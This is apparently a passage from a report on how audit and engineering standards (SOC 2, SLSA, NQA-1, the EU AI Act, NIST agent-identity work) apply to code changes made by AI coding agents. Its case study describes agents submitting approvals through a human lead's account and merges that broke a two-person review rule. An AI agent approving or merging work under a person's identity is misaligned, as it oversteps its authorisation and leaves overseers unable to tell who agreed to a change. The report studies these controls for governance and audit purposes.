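The SOC 2 criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, and criterion CC8.1 covers changes to systems. According to Manji, it calls for companies to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but doesn't prescribe review by two people. Bashi chose to meet the criterion through approval by a second account.

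AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) acknowledges that applying the criteria requires judgement, and provides "points of focus" to help. *SOC Audit Reporting Guidance Is Changing*, by the accounting firm DiSanto Priest, explains that a company doesn't have to address every point. The AICPA revised these points in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged (Colby, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, 2023). An auditor might therefore accept a process in which agents submit approvals, provided that the company describes it accurately and can show that a person with authority was responsible for each decision.

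No auditor has yet tested this at Bashi. Manji expects an auditor to read approvals from the lead's account as the lead's own, and so plans to disclose that agents submitted them. An auditor might also object that one account could approve changes, merge them and suspend the rule, which would be a weakness even without agents. Manji expects an auditor to treat emergency exceptions approved late under a recorded procedure differently from those never approved. Of the 17 merges that broke Bashi's rule between 28 September and 2 October, 13 received approval afterwards and four never did.

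SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering, is more explicit about people. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels for managing code:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The team uses version control |
| 2 | The platform preserves the history and records who made each change, and when |
| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the team's rules |
| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch |

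SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Their agreement must cover the final version, so an approval of an earlier commit doesn't count. Bashi couldn't show that the 71 merges met this requirement, because its records don't establish that a second person agreed. Bashi also couldn't claim continuous enforcement from before 3 October, because under SLSA a control's continuity restarts after any lapse.

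An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from review, such as a bot that updates libraries, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows whatever one developer types would probably not qualify. None of the four levels requires a reason for a change, so the shop could reach Level 4 without recording why the cap was 100.

The nuclear industry's NQA-1 standard has about 150 requirements for software and applies them more strictly to software that affects safety. Bhave and colleagues explain that it requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. Idaho National Laboratory's quality plan specifies an independent human reviewer, so no agent can fill this role there, not even one whose job is to look for faults in another agent's work.

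The laboratory counts the person who directs an agent as the author, however much of the code the agent wrote. If the shop followed the same rule, the engineer who directed worker A would count as the author and couldn't also be the independent reviewer, and adding a reviewer agent wouldn't make the review independent.

One of the laboratory's test cases shows why the laboratory insists on a human auditor. An agent implementing a published model left out a term for the repair of radiation damage because the original publication was ambiguous. Automated checks alone didn't catch the mistake, and a human reviewer found it with the help of extensive testing. A second agent working from the same publication might have repeated the error.

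The laboratory's rules also come close to requiring a decision record. Contributors must state how much AI was involved in each contribution and link to an issue that explains the purpose of the change, the reasons for its design and its expected effects. Bhave and colleagues trace these rules to specific clauses of NQA-1. Fusion software such as TMAP8 doesn't have to meet the standard, but the laboratory developed it to comply.

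### The EU AI Act's logging duty

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its logging duty covers high-risk AI systems, not software development by agents in general. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and assessing whether a person should receive credit. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. Articles 19 and 26 normally require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

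If agents wrote a program that scores loan applicants, the logging duty would apply to the program's operation, not to the sessions in which the agents wrote it.

The Act's documentation rules are more relevant to decisions made during development. Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider of a high-risk system to describe its key design choices, including the reasons and assumptions behind them. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years. A company could use its decision records to prepare the documentation. The shop's rate limiter is ordinary software and wouldn't fall under either duty.

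The original Act set August 2026 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should therefore check the dates in the current text of the Act.

### Government and industry advice on agents' identities

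The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for identifying agents, but has not set requirements for them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asks companies how agents could log their actions and intentions so that others can verify the logs and nobody can secretly alter them. It also asks how to link an agent's action to a person's authorisation. Software development is one of three uses the project might cover.

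The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). At that point, NIST was still planning a project to demonstrate possible solutions. The project would eventually produce a practice guide that companies could choose to follow.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. It warns that agents running under a developer's local account, as many coding agents do, undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they can't later deny it. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October with principles for designing such systems.

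The August post also warns against asking people for approval too often, which leads to what van Heesch and colleagues call fly-by approval. An auditor would then find many approvals from real people but little evidence that they had considered what they were approving. The shop would do better to ask the engineer about the cap than about each of worker A's commands.

An industry paper, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to facts that others can verify, such as a signature for its current code and model. The system would check this identity each time the agent performed a critical operation. An audit trail could then show which version of worker A had edited the limiter, but not why the worker chose 100.

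Standards bodies are still discussing how to identify agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the question came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which included a session on delegation and traceability. Flanagan also asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. A log that links every agent to a person could help an auditor, but it could also give an employer a detailed record of that person's working day.

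### Project rules on evidence

A project can also set its own rules for what agents must supply with a change. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 GitHub repositories and found many instruction files for agents and scattered rules about AI. None of the repositories had a complete set of rules for what evidence a contributor must prepare, what a reviewer must verify and who has the final say.

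The Agent Governance Manifest is a proposed set of rules stored in the repository. It assigns risk levels to parts of the project and specifies the evidence each requires. The contributor's agent prepares the evidence, and the contributor confirms it. The reviewer receives a list of anything missing and a status showing whether the change is ready for review. Maintainers still decide whether to accept the change.

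A simplified rule for the orders service might look like this:

```yaml
area: limits on client requests
risk: high
evidence:
  - load test at the proposed limit
  - higher limits tested, and the reason for rejecting them
confirmation: engineer who owns the orders service
if_incomplete: do not merge
```

Under this rule, worker A would have to report the timeout at 300 before anyone could merge the limiter. The missing tests between 100 and 300 might also become obvious.

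Gao and colleagues tested the review step with 15 people. Reviewers identified the correct risk level in 37 of 38 tasks with the manifest's materials, and in 15 of 37 without them. They also rated the materials more helpful, at 6.14 out of 7 against 3.27. Another 15 people then used agents to prepare evidence for 45 tasks. All the final packages described the change's risk, evidence and review status correctly, and 41 passed a strict format check.

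These results show that people can follow the process and find the information they need. Identifying the right risk level is easier than judging whether a change is safe, so the results don't show that reviewers would accept fewer bad changes. The contributor's confirmation could also share the weakness of Bashi's approvals. If worker A can confirm the evidence through the engineer's account, the completed form won't show whether the engineer agreed to the cap.
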